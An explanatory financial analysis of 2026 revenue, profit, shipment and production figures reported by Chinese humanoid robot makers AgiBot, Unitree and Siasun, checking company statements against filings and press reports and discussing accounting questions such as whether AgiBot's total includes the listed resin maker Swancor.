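# Revenue growth at AgiBot and other Chinese humanoid robot makers

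## What did the robot makers report in October 2026?

On 29 October 2026, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reported in *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that several Chinese makers of humanoid robots had sharply increased their sales. Humanoid robots have a roughly human upper body and arms, and some walk on two legs while others roll on wheels. More than 140 companies in China make them. The newspaper cited a Xinhua News Agency count that these companies shipped 14,400 robots in 2025, about 80% of the world total.

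The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, publishes the Global Times. The Global Times therefore has good reason to present a Chinese industry favorably, but that doesn't make its numbers wrong. Most of them come from the companies, and two of the three companies have filed accounts that readers can check.

Peng Zhihui, co-founder of AgiBot, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2023, said on the day of the article that the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 was nearly 2 billion yuan (about $300 million). AgiBot had reported 1.05 billion yuan for all of 2025. The company also said that it had built a total of 20,000 humanoid robots by September and shipped 9,700 in the first half of the year. Those shipments gave it 43.1% of the world market, according to the research firm Counterpoint.

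Unitree Robotics is a Hangzhou company that first became known for four-legged robots. It listed on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange board for technology companies, in August 2026. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was 1.817 billion yuan, up 55.71% from a year earlier, and its net profit rose 270.54% to 387 million yuan. The third company, Siasun Robot & Automation, makes industrial robots in Shenyang, and its shares trade in Shenzhen. Its third-quarter revenue was 986 million yuan, up 76.6%.

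These figures cover six months for AgiBot, nine for Unitree and three for Siasun, so they can't be compared directly. Subtracting Unitree's third-quarter revenue (665 million yuan) from its nine-month total leaves about 1.15 billion yuan for the first half. If Peng's number is right, AgiBot's revenue over the same six months was roughly 1.7 times Unitree's.

### Revenue, profit, production and shipments

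Revenue is the value of the goods and services a company records as sold in a period, before subtracting costs. Net profit is what is left for shareholders after all costs, including one-off items. Revenue can rise while net profit falls, as happened at Siasun, whose net loss doubled in the quarter when its revenue rose by more than 75%.

Production figures are a poor guide to sales. They count robots that have left the assembly line, whether or not anyone has bought them, while shipment figures count robots that a maker has sent to customers or dealers. *China's humanoid robot makers eye global expansion* (Zhang, 2026) reported that China's industry ministry put the country's output of humanoids in the first half of 2026 at more than 40,000. For the same months, the research firm IDC attributed a little over 19,000 shipments to China, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). The ministry and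 IDC may well define a humanoid differently, so the gap between their figures is not a reliable count of unsold robots.

Orders take even longer to become revenue. Jiang (江, 2026), in *订单火热却赚不到钱*, a review of the sector's third-quarter results, points out that a robot maker that wins a tender must still deliver the machines, get them working and have the customer accept them, all of which takes time.

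"Embodied AI", the other phrase that recurs in the companies' statements, means AI that perceives and acts through a physical body. In the industry overview (*行業概覽*) of its draft prospectus, one company applying to list in Hong Kong contrasts conventional robots, which mostly repeat pre-programmed movements in a setting arranged for them, with embodied-AI robots, which sense their surroundings, decide what to do and adapt to unplanned changes. Another applicant defines a humanoid robot in its glossary (*詞彙表*) as one that imitates the human body in form and usually has human-like mobility and the ability to make its own decisions in complex tasks. A human-shaped robot that performs a fixed dance routine or is steered by remote control has little of that autonomy, but it would normally still count as a humanoid in the sales figures.

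### What stands behind each figure

| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue (million yuan) | Change on a year earlier | Net profit (million yuan) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | January–June | nearly 2,000 | not given | not given | Peng's statement at a company event |
| Unitree | January–September | 1,817 | +55.7% | 387 | Quarterly report |
| Unitree | July–September | 665 | +69.9% | 113 | Quarterly report |
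| Siasun | January–September | 2,437 | +9.9% | −318 | Quarterly report |
| Siasun | July–September | 986 | +76.6% | −129 | Quarterly report |

The quarterly reports are the strongest evidence here. At the start of Siasun's (新松机器人) *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), the directors guarantee that the contents are true, accurate and complete, and accept individual and joint legal liability for them. The quarter's accounts were unaudited, so year-end adjustments could still change them. But the report includes a balance sheet and explains the large changes, so an outsider can check the numbers against each other.

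AgiBot's market share is less certain. Counterpoint estimated it at 43.1%, while IDC estimated about 35% for the same half-year, on a little over 8,600 robots. Both firms ranked AgiBot first. It also isn't clear how independent of AgiBot the 9,700 figure is. The Global Times attributed it to Counterpoint's data, while Caixin (财新网), in *智元上半年营收近20亿元 回应"AI击穿具身智能* (2026), reported that Peng gave it at the event as AgiBot's own shipment figure. The company may have supplied the number to Counterpoint or taken it from them.

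AgiBot's revenue figure is the hardest to check of all those in the article. Peng gave it at the company's Innovation Day in Shanghai, the day after Unitree published its first results as a listed company. He is in a position to know, and the figure may be accurate. But "nearly 2 billion" is a rounded number, and neither the Global Times nor Caixin reported a profit figure, a breakdown by customer or a set of accounts with it.

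It is also unclear whether all 20,000 robots are humanoids. The Global Times called them general-purpose humanoids, but Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026), an account of the same speech, calls the 20,000th machine an "embodied intelligent robot", and Caixin wrote only of robots. The total covers the period from the company's first robot to September 2026, so subtracting the half-year's shipments from it does not give the unsold stock.

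### What the Global Times left out

The newspaper compared AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 with its revenue for all of 2025 and gave no figure for the first half of 2025, so an exact year-on-year growth rate can't be calculated. If both of the company's figures are right, revenue grew by at least about 90%, because the first half of 2025 could hardly have brought in more than the full year's 1.05 billion yuan. If 2025 sales were split evenly between the two halves, growth was about 280%. This wide range makes AgiBot's growth hard to compare with Unitree's 55.71%.

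The omission is more pointed for Unitree. The Global Times reported the nine-month rise in net profit but gave only revenue for the third quarter, so someone who read nothing else would think Unitree's profit was soaring in October. *宇树科技前三季度营收18亿元* (2026), published that same morning in Shanghai Securities News (上海证券报), reported that third-quarter net profit fell 17.37% to 113 million yuan. Jiang attributes the nine-month jump mainly to an unusually low base, because share awards to staff had reduced profit in 2025. Caixin's headline on the same results was about slower revenue growth and lower profit.

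### Does Siasun belong in the comparison?

Almost none of Siasun's 76.6% growth seems to have had to do with humanoid robots. The newspaper reported the figure under a headline about humanoid robot firms. It did call Siasun an "industrial robot giant", but it didn't say how much of the growth was related to humanoids.

Siasun's revenue rose by only 9.87% over the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the third quarter from both years shows that first-half revenue fell by about 13%. Siasun told the China Business Journal that third-quarter revenue jumped because overseas customers had signed off finished projects more quickly and its semiconductor equipment business had expanded, according to *新松机器人前三季度增收不增利* (2026), carried by Eastmoney (东方财富网). The article mentions humanoids as an area of research spending and as a range of products in reserve, including a two-legged model and a wheeled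 one.

The company's own breakdown of 2025 points the same way. In a record of questions from investors on 8 May 2026, Siasun's *投资者关系活动记录表* (2026), management listed five lines of business:

- assembly and testing lines, 36.22% of revenue
- industrial robots, 26.61%
- logistics and warehouse automation, 17.81%
- semiconductor equipment, 12.74%
- transport automation, 6.33%

Together they make up 99.7% of total revenue of about 4.1 billion yuan, which leaves roughly 12 million yuan. Siasun might book humanoids under industrial robots, so its humanoid revenue could be higher than that. But when an investor asked at the same session whether the company was using its humanoids in bulk in its own factory, management said it was running trials there and had not yet begun mass production. A company at that stage is unlikely to have much humanoid revenue recorded under another line.

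For now, humanoids are a cost to Siasun. Its research spending, some of it on humanoids, rose 58.15% to 236 million yuan in the nine months, which helped widen the net loss to 318 million yuan. The rest of the increase in the loss came from exchange-rate losses and losses at companies in which Siasun holds stakes.

Stock analysts already separate industrial robot makers from humanoid makers. In *机器人行业2026年中报总结*, a China Merchants Securities review of half-year results, Guo, Ge and Zheng (郭, 葛 and 郑, 2026) put Siasun among five industrial robot makers, whose combined revenue grew 5.59% in the first half of 2026. Revenue at their five humanoid makers, including Unitree and its competitor UBTech, grew 72.8%. The comparison should therefore exclude Siasun. Excluding it doesn't weaken the case for fast growth, since the humanoid makers are growing far faster than the industrial ones.

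### Wang Peng's explanation

Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, where he is an associate research fellow, described the industry to the Global Times as being at a "critical takeoff stage". He attributed the growth to the companies' new ability to mass-produce, a wider range of uses in China and rising sales abroad. He said that early growth had depended on orders for demonstrations and government-backed pilot projects, and that this phase was giving way to steady use by commercial customers in industry, cultural tourism, research and education. He added that the leading firms were moving from selling hardware alone to selling complete systems with long-term service.

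All five humanoid robot makers that Guo and colleagues followed increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, by between 31.8% and 135.8%. According to Zhang, AgiBot said in July that overseas business made up more than 30% of its total for the year, though this too is the company's own figure.

The claim about who is buying, and why, is much less certain. Three days before Wang spoke, Unitree said in a notice that the humanoid industry was still in the early stage of commercialisation. JRJ (金融界) listed the notice in *今日晚间重要公告抢先看* (2026). Companies tend to write such notices cautiously, so the wording is limited evidence, but it is an odd thing for a market leader to write if the pilot phase is over.

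Government-backed orders have also continued. According to Jiang, the industry ministry and the state-assets regulator began a campaign in June 2026 to identify more than a hundred high-value uses for humanoids by the end of the year and to make deployment possible on a scale of ten thousand robots. The campaign sets targets for local governments and companies owned by the central government. State Grid and other state energy companies have also started buying robots in batches, beginning with a pilot batch. They are seeking robots ranging from four-legged inspection models to humanoids for work on live power lines, and AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech have all bid. Jiang counts these purchases among the main forces in the quarter, but warns that some are demonstrations that may not lead to large repeat orders.

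Wang could still be right. A grid company that needs dangerous work done on live cables is a real customer, whoever owns it, and a pilot can turn into routine purchasing. But his categories are loose. A university laboratory that buys a humanoid to study it and a theme park that buys one to pour tea for visitors are both paying customers, but neither purchase shows that the robot can do a job more cheaply than a person. Wang's account of the shift depends on how revenue divides between such buyers and factories that put the robots to work, and on how many customers buy again after a trial, but he offered no figures for either.

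## How fast has AgiBot grown, and can its figures be checked?

AgiBot says its revenue grew from almost nothing in 2023 to nearly 2 billion yuan in the first six months of 2026. It doesn't publish accounts, so outsiders depend on its executives and a few journalists, some of whom don't say where they got their numbers. Outsiders can still check the figures against each other, and one listed company that AgiBot's side controls does file accounts.

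### Founders and products

Deng Taihua and Peng Zhihui founded AgiBot in February 2023. Both came from Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, where Deng had worked for more than twenty years and run the computing products division. Peng had joined in 2020 through a recruitment scheme for exceptional young engineers, and was well known online for home-made inventions such as a self-driving bicycle. Lin and Wang (林 and 王, 2026) report in *从B站UP主到500亿上市公司，33岁天才少年再闯港交所*, a profile for the magazine China Entrepreneur, that Deng is chairman and chief executive and looks after operations, capital and the supply chain, while Peng is president, chief technology officer and the company's public face.

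Deng also controls the company. He owns only 2.6% of it directly, but he manages three holding vehicles that together own about 47.5%, according to company records cited in ITBear's *智元机器人融资后估值逾600亿元 港股上市进程尚未明朗* (2026). The same article, from a Chinese technology news site, lists four main product lines:

- Yuanzheng (远征), the A series: full-size humanoids on two legs
- Lingxi (灵犀), the X series: lighter humanoids on two legs
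- Jingling (精灵), the G series: two-armed robots on wheels
- Kutuo (酷拓): four-legged robots

AgiBot also sells a commercial cleaning robot. In *借壳传闻终结！智元从30万到10亿营收仅用三年，转身冲刺港股*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai, Hu (胡, 2026) reported that AgiBot has set up separate companies since late 2025 for robot rental, robot hands, training data and four-legged robots. Some of AgiBot's revenue may therefore come from rentals, data or robot dogs, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

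### Revenue and losses since 2023

At a conference for AgiBot's partners in April 2026, Deng gave revenue for the first three years. The net losses in the table come from Lin and Wang, who don't name a source for them.

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Net loss (million yuan) | Origin of the revenue figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 0.3 | 103 | Deng, April 2026 |
| 2024 | about 60 | 95 | Deng, April 2026 |
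| 2025 | 1,050 | 84 | Deng, April 2026 |
| January–March 2026 | above 1,000 | not given | Lin and Wang, no source named |
| January–June 2026 | nearly 2,000 | not given | Peng, October 2026 |

Some accounts put 2023 revenue at about 3 million yuan instead of 0.3 million. Either way, AgiBot sold almost nothing that year, so growth rates measured from 2023 mean little. Revenue in 2024 was 200 times Deng's figure for 2023, but the increase was only about 60 million yuan. The jump in 2025 matters far more, because revenue rose 17.5-fold and AgiBot added almost 1 billion yuan of sales.

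If AgiBot took in more than 1 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and a little under 2 billion in the half-year, it took in less than 1 billion in the second quarter, so its revenue was flat or fell between the two quarters. This is compatible with growth since 2025, because second-quarter revenue could still have been far higher than in the same quarter a year earlier. But Lin and Wang wrote that growth was still speeding up in 2026, and the half-year total that Peng announced a month later doesn't support that.

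There are innocent explanations. In the first quarter, customers may have accepted a backlog of robots delivered at the end of 2025, or the mix of models may have shifted towards cheaper ones. The first-quarter figure may also be too high. It is the weakest number in the table, because no executive has publicly vouched for it.

AgiBot's July announcement of its listing plans offers some indirect support for a strong first quarter. The statement, which Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) carried as *全球最大的通用AI机器人公司智元创新表示，公司已启动赴港上市流程*, cited the consultancy China Insights for the claim that AgiBot was the world's largest "general-purpose AI robot" company by revenue in both 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but it gave no amounts. ITBear puts 2025 revenue at about 1.7 billion yuan for Unitree and about 2 billion for UBTech, while AgiBot reported only 1.05 billion. AgiBot can have ranked first only if China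 Insights left out much of what those two companies sell.

The reported losses are surprisingly small, totaling about 282 million yuan over the three years. AgiBot lost about 1.6 yuan for every yuan of revenue in 2024, but only 0.08 yuan in 2025. In absolute terms, the losses have hardly shrunk. Revenue grew by about 990 million yuan in 2025 while the loss narrowed by only 12 million, so costs, minus any subsidies and other income, rose by almost as much as revenue.

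Hu reported that Deng told the April conference AgiBot was in no hurry to make a net profit. Peng has said in interviews that the business can fund itself. Both could be true if customers pay early enough to cover AgiBot's bills, but that can't be checked without a cash-flow statement. Costs have probably risen in 2026. Caixin reported in October that the computer cluster AgiBot uses to train its AI models would approach 10,000 chips this year, which is expensive whether the company buys the chips or rents them.

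Before Peng's speech, a person familiar with the company told the news site ifeng (凤凰网) that first-half revenue was growing very quickly and that overseas buyers, especially in Europe, accounted for part of the increase (*智元联合创始人彭志辉：智元上半年营收近20亿*, 2026). This agrees with what Peng said, but it is weak confirmation because the person may well have been repeating the company's own figures.

### Are the production figures consistent with the sales?

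AgiBot announces every 5,000th robot it makes, so its production is easier to follow than its sales. The first three dates below come from ifeng's *智元启动赴港上市流程* (2026). AgiBot has given only the month for the last milestone, so the table shows the shortest and longest time AgiBot could have taken to reach it.

| Robot | Date | Days since the previous milestone | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000th | 8 December 2025 | – | not given |
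| 10,000th | 30 March 2026 | 112 | Yuanzheng A3 |
| 15,000th | 28 June 2026 | 90 | Jingling G2 |
| 20,000th | September 2026 | 65–94 | not given |

AgiBot took nearly three years to make its first 5,000 robots and less than four months to make the next 5,000. Its production rate then rose by about a quarter in the spring. In the summer, the rate may have stayed about the same or risen by up to about another 40%.

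AgiBot's production makes the flat second quarter a little stranger. The company built roughly 4,000 robots between January and March, assuming a steady pace since December, and about 5,000 between April and June. If the first-quarter revenue figure is right, it took in less money in the second quarter despite making more robots.

Shipments are a better test of AgiBot's figures. The research firm Omdia counted more than 5,100 AgiBot humanoids shipped in 2025, and AgiBot reports another 9,700 for the first half of 2026. That makes at least 14,800 of the roughly 15,100 robots AgiBot had built by the end of June. The numbers are possible, but they leave only about 300 robots for all shipments before 2025, warehouse stock, and the robots AgiBot kept for its own laboratories and demonstrations. AgiBot builds more than 50 robots a day, so 300 is about six days' output.

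IDC's lower count for the half-year, a little over 8,600, leaves about 1,400 robots, which looks like a more comfortable margin. A tight margin doesn't prove that AgiBot's shipment figure is wrong. The figure might, for example, include robots that AgiBot passes to its own rental or data companies. It would then be accurate but overstate sales to outside customers.

AgiBot doesn't seem to have published a full breakdown of its production by model. The table names two models only because those robots happened to be built at a round number or because the company picked them to mark it. The best clue to the breakdown is Deng's remark in April, reported by Lin and Wang, that AgiBot had shipped more than 2,000 Yuanzheng-series robots. It had built just over 10,000 robots of all kinds by then, so about a fifth were full-size, two-legged humanoids. The rest were smaller, ran on wheels or, if AgiBot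 includes such robots in its total, had four legs.

### How much revenue does each robot bring in?

Dividing 2 billion yuan by 9,700 robots gives about 206,000 yuan per robot for the first half of 2026. Using IDC's count gives about 233,000 yuan. Both figures are upper limits, because revenue was "nearly" 2 billion yuan and some of it presumably came from things other than humanoids.

The same calculation for 2025, using revenue of 1.05 billion yuan and Omdia's figure of 5,100 robots, also gives about 206,000 yuan per robot. If the figures cover the same businesses in both periods, AgiBot grew entirely by shipping more robots, with no change in average revenue per robot. That would be a good result while competitors are cutting prices, but a slightly odd one given how much the product range has changed.

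ITBear found that AgiBot's online shop listed a version of the Lingxi X2 at 155,000 yuan, the cleaning robot at 168,000 and a robot dog at 13,000. All three prices are below the average revenue per robot, so other income must be raising the average, probably from the larger Yuanzheng and Jingling models and from software, installation and service contracts.

A very different possibility is that some of the 2 billion yuan has nothing to do with robots.

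### Does the total include a resin maker?

In 2025 buyers linked to AgiBot bought 63.62% of Swancor (上纬新材) for about 2.1 billion yuan. Swancor is listed on the STAR Market and makes specialty resins, corrosion-resistant materials and materials for wind turbine blades. Many investors saw the purchase as a backdoor listing, in which a private company goes public by taking over a listed one and moving its own business into it. AgiBot has repeatedly denied this and is now seeking a separate listing in Hong Kong.

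Peng is Swancor's chairman. According to Hu, Swancor said in a February 2026 notice that he held no management post there and took no part in its research. A lawyer whom Hu quotes gave the likely reason, which is that Peng is AgiBot's technology chief and running research at both companies would blur the line between them. Swancor has its own robot brand, Qiyuan (启元), for individuals and families, while AgiBot keeps the industrial and commercial customers. Qiyuan's first product, the Q1, is 88 centimetres tall and starts at 19,999 yuan.

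Swancor's accounts for the first half of 2026 are public, and Zhidx's (智东西) *稚晖君掌舵的公司，半年营收8亿* (2026) goes through them. Revenue rose 2.42% from a year earlier to 803 million yuan, all of it from the existing business, as the company had not yet booked any revenue from consumer robots. It had a net loss of 167 million yuan, after a profit of about 30 million in the first half of 2025, almost entirely because it spent 164 million on robot research. Customers had paid 210 million yuan in advance for robots, enough to pay in full for about 10,500 Q1 robots at the model's lowest price.

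AgiBot's "nearly 2 billion" yuan may include those 803 million, which would make a large difference. According to Yicai's (第一财经) *今年上半年智元整体收入近20亿元* (2026), Peng gave the figure as AgiBot's "overall" (整体) revenue. None of the reports on his speech explains the word, which could cover all of AgiBot's product lines or the whole group. TMTPost's (钛媒体) *智元冲刺港股IPO，备战具身智能淘汰赛* (August 2026) counts five companies that AgiBot has incubated, at least 17 joint ventures and Swancor in the group.

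Accounting rules don't settle whether AgiBot's total includes Swancor's revenue either. A parent company must count all the revenue of any company it controls, even if it owns only part of the shares. If AgiBot controls Swancor, its total would include the full 803 million yuan, not just 63.62% of it. But the shares belong to two partnerships acting together. AgiBot's operating company and its core team set up one of them, and the other is a related party. AgiBot's consolidated accounts should include Swancor if AgiBot itself controls the partnerships, but might not if Deng or other insiders control them personally.

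The table shows both cases, ignoring any sales between AgiBot and Swancor. Peng rounded his total up, so AgiBot's true figures would be slightly lower in both columns.

| First half of 2026 | If Swancor is not in the 2 billion | If Swancor is in the 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot's revenue without Swancor | 2,000 million yuan | 1,197 million yuan |
| Per robot, on AgiBot's 9,700 shipments | 206,000 yuan | 123,000 yuan |
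| Per robot, on IDC's 8,600 shipments | 233,000 yuan | 139,000 yuan |
| Compared with all of 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.14 times |
| Compared with Unitree's first half (1,152 million) | 1.7 times | about the same |
| Compared with UBTech's first half (about 1,270 million) | 1.6 times | slightly less |

If Swancor is included, AgiBot is still growing, and probably fast, since 1.2 billion yuan in six months would be more than it earned in all of 2025. But it would no longer have a wide lead over the other humanoid makers, and UBTech's revenue would have been higher.

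Revenue per robot mildly suggests that Peng's figure excludes Swancor. If it does, revenue per robot is the same as in 2025, when Swancor's resin business can have contributed at most a few months of sales. If the figure includes Swancor, revenue per robot has fallen by 40% since 2025, which is possible because AgiBot may be selling more small robots or giving larger discounts. Peng's audience would also naturally have compared his figure with the 1.05 billion yuan that Deng gave in April, which is another reason to think he left Swancor out. Neither point is strong evidence, and AgiBot could settle the question by saying whether the figure includes Swancor.

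Whether Swancor belongs in AgiBot's accounts also affects AgiBot's losses. AgiBot's side owns 63.62% of Swancor, so its share of Swancor's half-year loss is about 106 million yuan, more than AgiBot reportedly lost in all of 2025. If Swancor is included, AgiBot's losses may well have stopped shrinking in 2026, unless its main robot business has become profitable.

Swancor's filings will become more useful because the company planned to start delivering its robots on 1 October. The share incentive plan it published in August requires new businesses to provide at least 25% of its 2026 revenue. If the materials business keeps up its first-half pace, robot sales would need to reach about 535 million yuan, nearly all of it in the last three months of the year. The prepayments cover about 40% of that. Swancor's annual report will show whether it met the requirement, but AgiBot's own targets can't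 be checked this way.

### The 10 billion yuan target

Deng has set AgiBot revenue targets of 1 billion yuan in 2025, more than 10 billion in 2027 and 100 billion in 2030. By his own figures, AgiBot exceeded the 2025 target by 5%.

To grow from 1.05 billion yuan to 10 billion in two years, AgiBot would have to slightly more than triple its revenue each year, reaching about 3.2 billion in 2026. If it brought in nearly 2 billion in the first half without Swancor, it is ahead of that pace and needs only about 1.2 billion more by December. If that total includes Swancor, the robot business needs about 2 billion in the second half, far more than it brought in during the first.

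The 2027 step is harder in both cases. At 206,000 yuan per robot, 10 billion yuan corresponds to about 48,500 robots in a year. The last 5,000 robots took between 65 and 94 days, a rate of 19,000 to 28,000 a year, so AgiBot would have to build and sell roughly twice as many. It would also have to keep its average revenue per robot from falling while its sister brand sells a humanoid for under 20,000 yuan. Doubling production looks feasible because AgiBot has already sped up so much, but production figures don't show whether enough customers will pay an average of 206,000 yuan per robot.

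Meeting the 2030 target would require another tenfold increase in three years, or about 485,000 robots a year at today's average. The target is better read as an ambition than as a forecast.

### When will there be audited figures?

AgiBot had not published a prospectus by early December 2026. The company confirmed in July that it had started preparing to list in Hong Kong, but ITBear reported on 2 December that it had seen no public sign of an application since. ifeng's *智元完成数十亿元融资，最新估值超过600亿元* (2026) noted on 1 December that AgiBot had still not disclosed when it would file. The revenue figure Peng gave in October is still the most recent.

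AgiBot has just raised several billion yuan, and the Hong Kong exchange requires a company that takes new money this late to wait 120 days before its shares can trade. Zheng (郑, 2026), in *消息称：智元完成新一轮数十亿元融资，估值超600亿元*, expects this may delay the listing until 2027. Audited accounts could come out sooner, because Hong Kong applicants normally publish a draft prospectus months before they list. Hu describes one listing route, for technology companies that don't yet make a profit, that requires a record of at least three financial years. AgiBot now has three, 2023 to 2025, so its accounts should cover every year for which Deng has given a figure.

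An audit can change such figures greatly. Lin and Wang cite a report by ifeng's finance desk that the audit for a leading embodied-AI company's share sale cut its revenue by half, because nearly half had come from related parties and miscellaneous sources. Their article doesn't identify the company. AgiBot has also sold robots to a related party, a joint venture in which it holds a stake, so its auditors will have to examine similar sales.

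## Are the companies making money?

Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, but its recurring profit margin was about half what it had been a year earlier. UBTech, a Shenzhen company whose shares trade in Hong Kong, doubled its revenue in the first half of 2026 but still lost 339 million yuan. AgiBot has reportedly lost money every year, but outsiders can't examine its costs the way they can Unitree's and UBTech's.

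### Unitree's growth up to 2025

Unitree's (宇树科技) *招股说明书* (2026), the prospectus it filed in May before listing, contains three years of audited accounts.

| Million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 159 | 393 | 1,699 |
| Gross margin | 44.2% | 56.7% | 60.1% |
| Research spending | 50 | 70 | 145 |
| Net profit | −11 | 95 | 278 |
| Recurring net profit | −18 | 78 | 591 |
| Cash from operations | 5 | 192 | 670 |

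Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the products. Recurring net profit excludes one-off gains and charges, and Chinese listed companies must report it alongside ordinary net profit.

Unitree's revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 while its research spending only doubled, so its recurring profit was about 35% of revenue, a margin few manufacturers achieve. Unitree attributes the growth to a worldwide surge of interest in embodied AI that began early that year, but warned in its prospectus that the interest was already fading.

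Humanoids brought in 868 million yuan of Unitree's 2025 revenue, just over half. Most of the rest, 698 million, came from four-legged robots. Unitree doesn't report a separate profit for each, so its total profit can't be treated as profit from humanoids alone.

### Unitree in 2026

Unitree's revenue of 1.817 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026 already exceeded its revenue for all of 2025, but its quarterly results differed greatly. The second-quarter figures in the table are the nine-month totals minus the first and third quarters. The first- and third-quarter gross margins come from Z Finance's analysis of the results, *宇树上市首份季报* (2026).

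| 2026 | Revenue (million yuan) | Change on a year earlier | Gross margin | Net profit (million yuan) | Recurring net profit (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 423 | +68% | 58.4% | 50 | 40 |
| April–June | 729 | +39% | about 54.5% | 224 | 204 |
| July–September | 665 | +70% | 50.6% | 113 | 105 |

Unitree's growth is much slower than in 2025, when revenue rose 333%, but it didn't slow steadily during 2026. The drop in revenue between the second and third quarters isn't very worrying, because revenue also fell about 25% between those quarters in 2025 and may usually dip in summer.

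The drop in profit is harder to excuse. Recurring profit fell by 48% from the second quarter to the third, although revenue fell by only 9%. In 2025 recurring profit had fallen by about 42%, but revenue had fallen by much more than 9%.

### How did net profit rise while recurring profit fell?

Net profit rose 270.54% over the nine months, but recurring net profit fell 18.78%. Nearly all of the difference is due to share awards that reduced net profit in the 2025 comparison period.

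Unitree employees own shares in the company through a holding vehicle. In June 2025 the vehicle bought new shares to keep its stake from shrinking. When such a vehicle pays less than the shares are worth, accounting rules treat the difference as a staff cost. Unitree recorded a charge of 349 million yuan, all under administrative expenses. The charge reduced reported profit by the full amount, although no cash left the company.

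Unitree's net profit in the first nine months of 2025 was about 104 million yuan, and its recurring profit was about 430 million. These figures are calculated from the results a year later, when net profit rose 270.54% to 387 million yuan (387 ÷ 3.7054) and recurring profit fell 18.78% to 349 million (349 ÷ 0.8122).

| January–September, million yuan | 2025 (reconstructed) | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
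| Recurring net profit | 430 | 349 | −18.78% |
| Charge for employee shares | −349 | 0 | |
| Other one-off items, net | +24 | +38 | |
| Net profit | 104 | 387 | +270.54% |

The 2025 column is off by one million because the figures are rounded. The 2025 charge and the 2026 recurring profit are both 349 million by coincidence.

The reconstruction can be checked against the prospectus, which gives a net loss of 32 million yuan and a recurring profit of 302 million for the first half of 2025. The same method gives a net profit of about 136 million and a recurring profit of about 127 million for the third quarter. Adding the two periods again gives a net profit of about 104 million and a recurring profit of about 430 million.

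Without the share charge, net profit for the first nine months of 2025 would have been about 453 million yuan, and profit for the same period of 2026 would have shown a fall of roughly 15%. The charge came in the first half of 2025, so it doesn't distort the third-quarter comparison. In that quarter, recurring profit fell 17.42%, almost exactly as much as net profit.

Even those figures make Unitree's results look slightly better than they were. Caixin reported that third-quarter profit before tax fell 27.78%, to 112 million yuan. Net profit was slightly higher, at 113 million, so Unitree must have booked a small tax credit, whereas a year earlier it had a tax expense of about 19 million. The credit probably came from the extra tax deduction China gives companies for research spending.

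Employee shares may also cost Unitree more in future. Founder Wang Xingxing plans to transfer his entire interest in the holding vehicle to staff, at least half of it within two calendar years, starting three years after the listing. Unitree warns in the prospectus that the charges could be large. It would spread them over the years that employees agree to stay, so they may well reduce recurring profit too.

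### What squeezed Unitree's profit?

Unitree's costs grew much faster than its sales. Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦, 2026) reports in *宇树科技Q3营收同比增长69.93%，扣非净利润下降17.42%，研发费用激增249.58%* that the cost of making its products rose about 78% in the nine months, from 470 million to 836 million yuan. Research spending nearly tripled and selling costs tripled. The table shows what happened to each 100 yuan of revenue.

| Yuan per 100 yuan of revenue, January–September | 2025 | 2026 | Effect on profit |
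|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 59.7 | 54.0 | −5.7 |
| Research | 7.7 | 14.5 | −6.7 |
| Selling | 6.5 | 12.7 | −6.1 |
| Administration, without the share charge | 2.7 | 4.0 | −1.3 |
| Recurring net profit | 36.8 | 19.2 | −17.6 |

The first four effects add up to about 20 yuan, and lower tax and some smaller items offset the rest. Research accounts for about a third of the squeeze, selling costs for a little less than a third, and the lower gross margin for nearly 30%.

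Gross profit rose by 284 million yuan, but research spending rose by 173 million and selling costs by 154 million, together more than the increase in gross profit. Reported administrative expenses fell from 381 million to 73.5 million yuan, but with the share charge removed from the 2025 figure, they more than doubled, rising by roughly 42 million.

Unitree attributes the extra research spending to AI models and the computing power to train them, a larger research team, and new products. It hasn't published how much went to each. Selling costs rose partly because the company advertised heavily around the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's Lunar New Year show, on which its robots performed. Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026) also mentions a larger sales force. Most of the Gala spending fell in the first quarter, when recurring profit was only 40 million yuan. Selling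 costs should therefore take a smaller share of revenue later in the year, unless Unitree advertises heavily again.

Research spending accounted for a larger part of the fall in profit margin in the third quarter, though still less than half. It rose from 9.3% of revenue to 19.1%, nearly 10 points, while profit before tax fell from about 40% of revenue to 17%, about 23 points.

### Inventory and cash

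Unitree's inventory of parts, unfinished robots and finished stock grew from 368 million yuan at the end of 2025 to 1.019 billion at the end of September. Unitree would need about nine months to sell that much at the third quarter's pace.

Gasgoo takes the increase in inventory to mean that Unitree is buying components for upcoming orders. Memory chips had also become much more expensive by the time of the prospectus, so buying early may have saved money. But the totals don't separate components from finished robots, so the increase could also include robots that Unitree expected to sell and didn't.

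Finished robots are riskier to hold, because a company must write down stock that it can no longer sell for what it cost. At the end of 2025, Unitree had set aside about 25 million yuan for this, or 6.26% of its inventory. At the same rate, it would now need about 68 million. The additional 43 million would be a charge equal to about 41% of the 105 million in recurring profit it made in its latest quarter.

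Cash from operations, meaning receipts from customers minus payments to suppliers, staff and others, fell 54.69% to 194 million yuan. This implies a 2025 figure of about 428 million, almost the same as that period's recurring profit. In 2026, operations produced only 56 yuan of cash for every 100 yuan of recurring profit.

Unitree says it paid more for materials, wages, research and selling as it grew. Much of the extra spending appears to have gone into inventory, which rose by 651 million yuan on the balance sheet. The amount Unitree owed its suppliers rose by 448 million, so suppliers in effect financed about two-thirds of the inventory increase. Unitree had to pay for the remaining roughly 200 million, which is about the same as the gap between its net profit and its cash from operations. Other items will have both widened and narrowed that gap, so the close match is partly luck.

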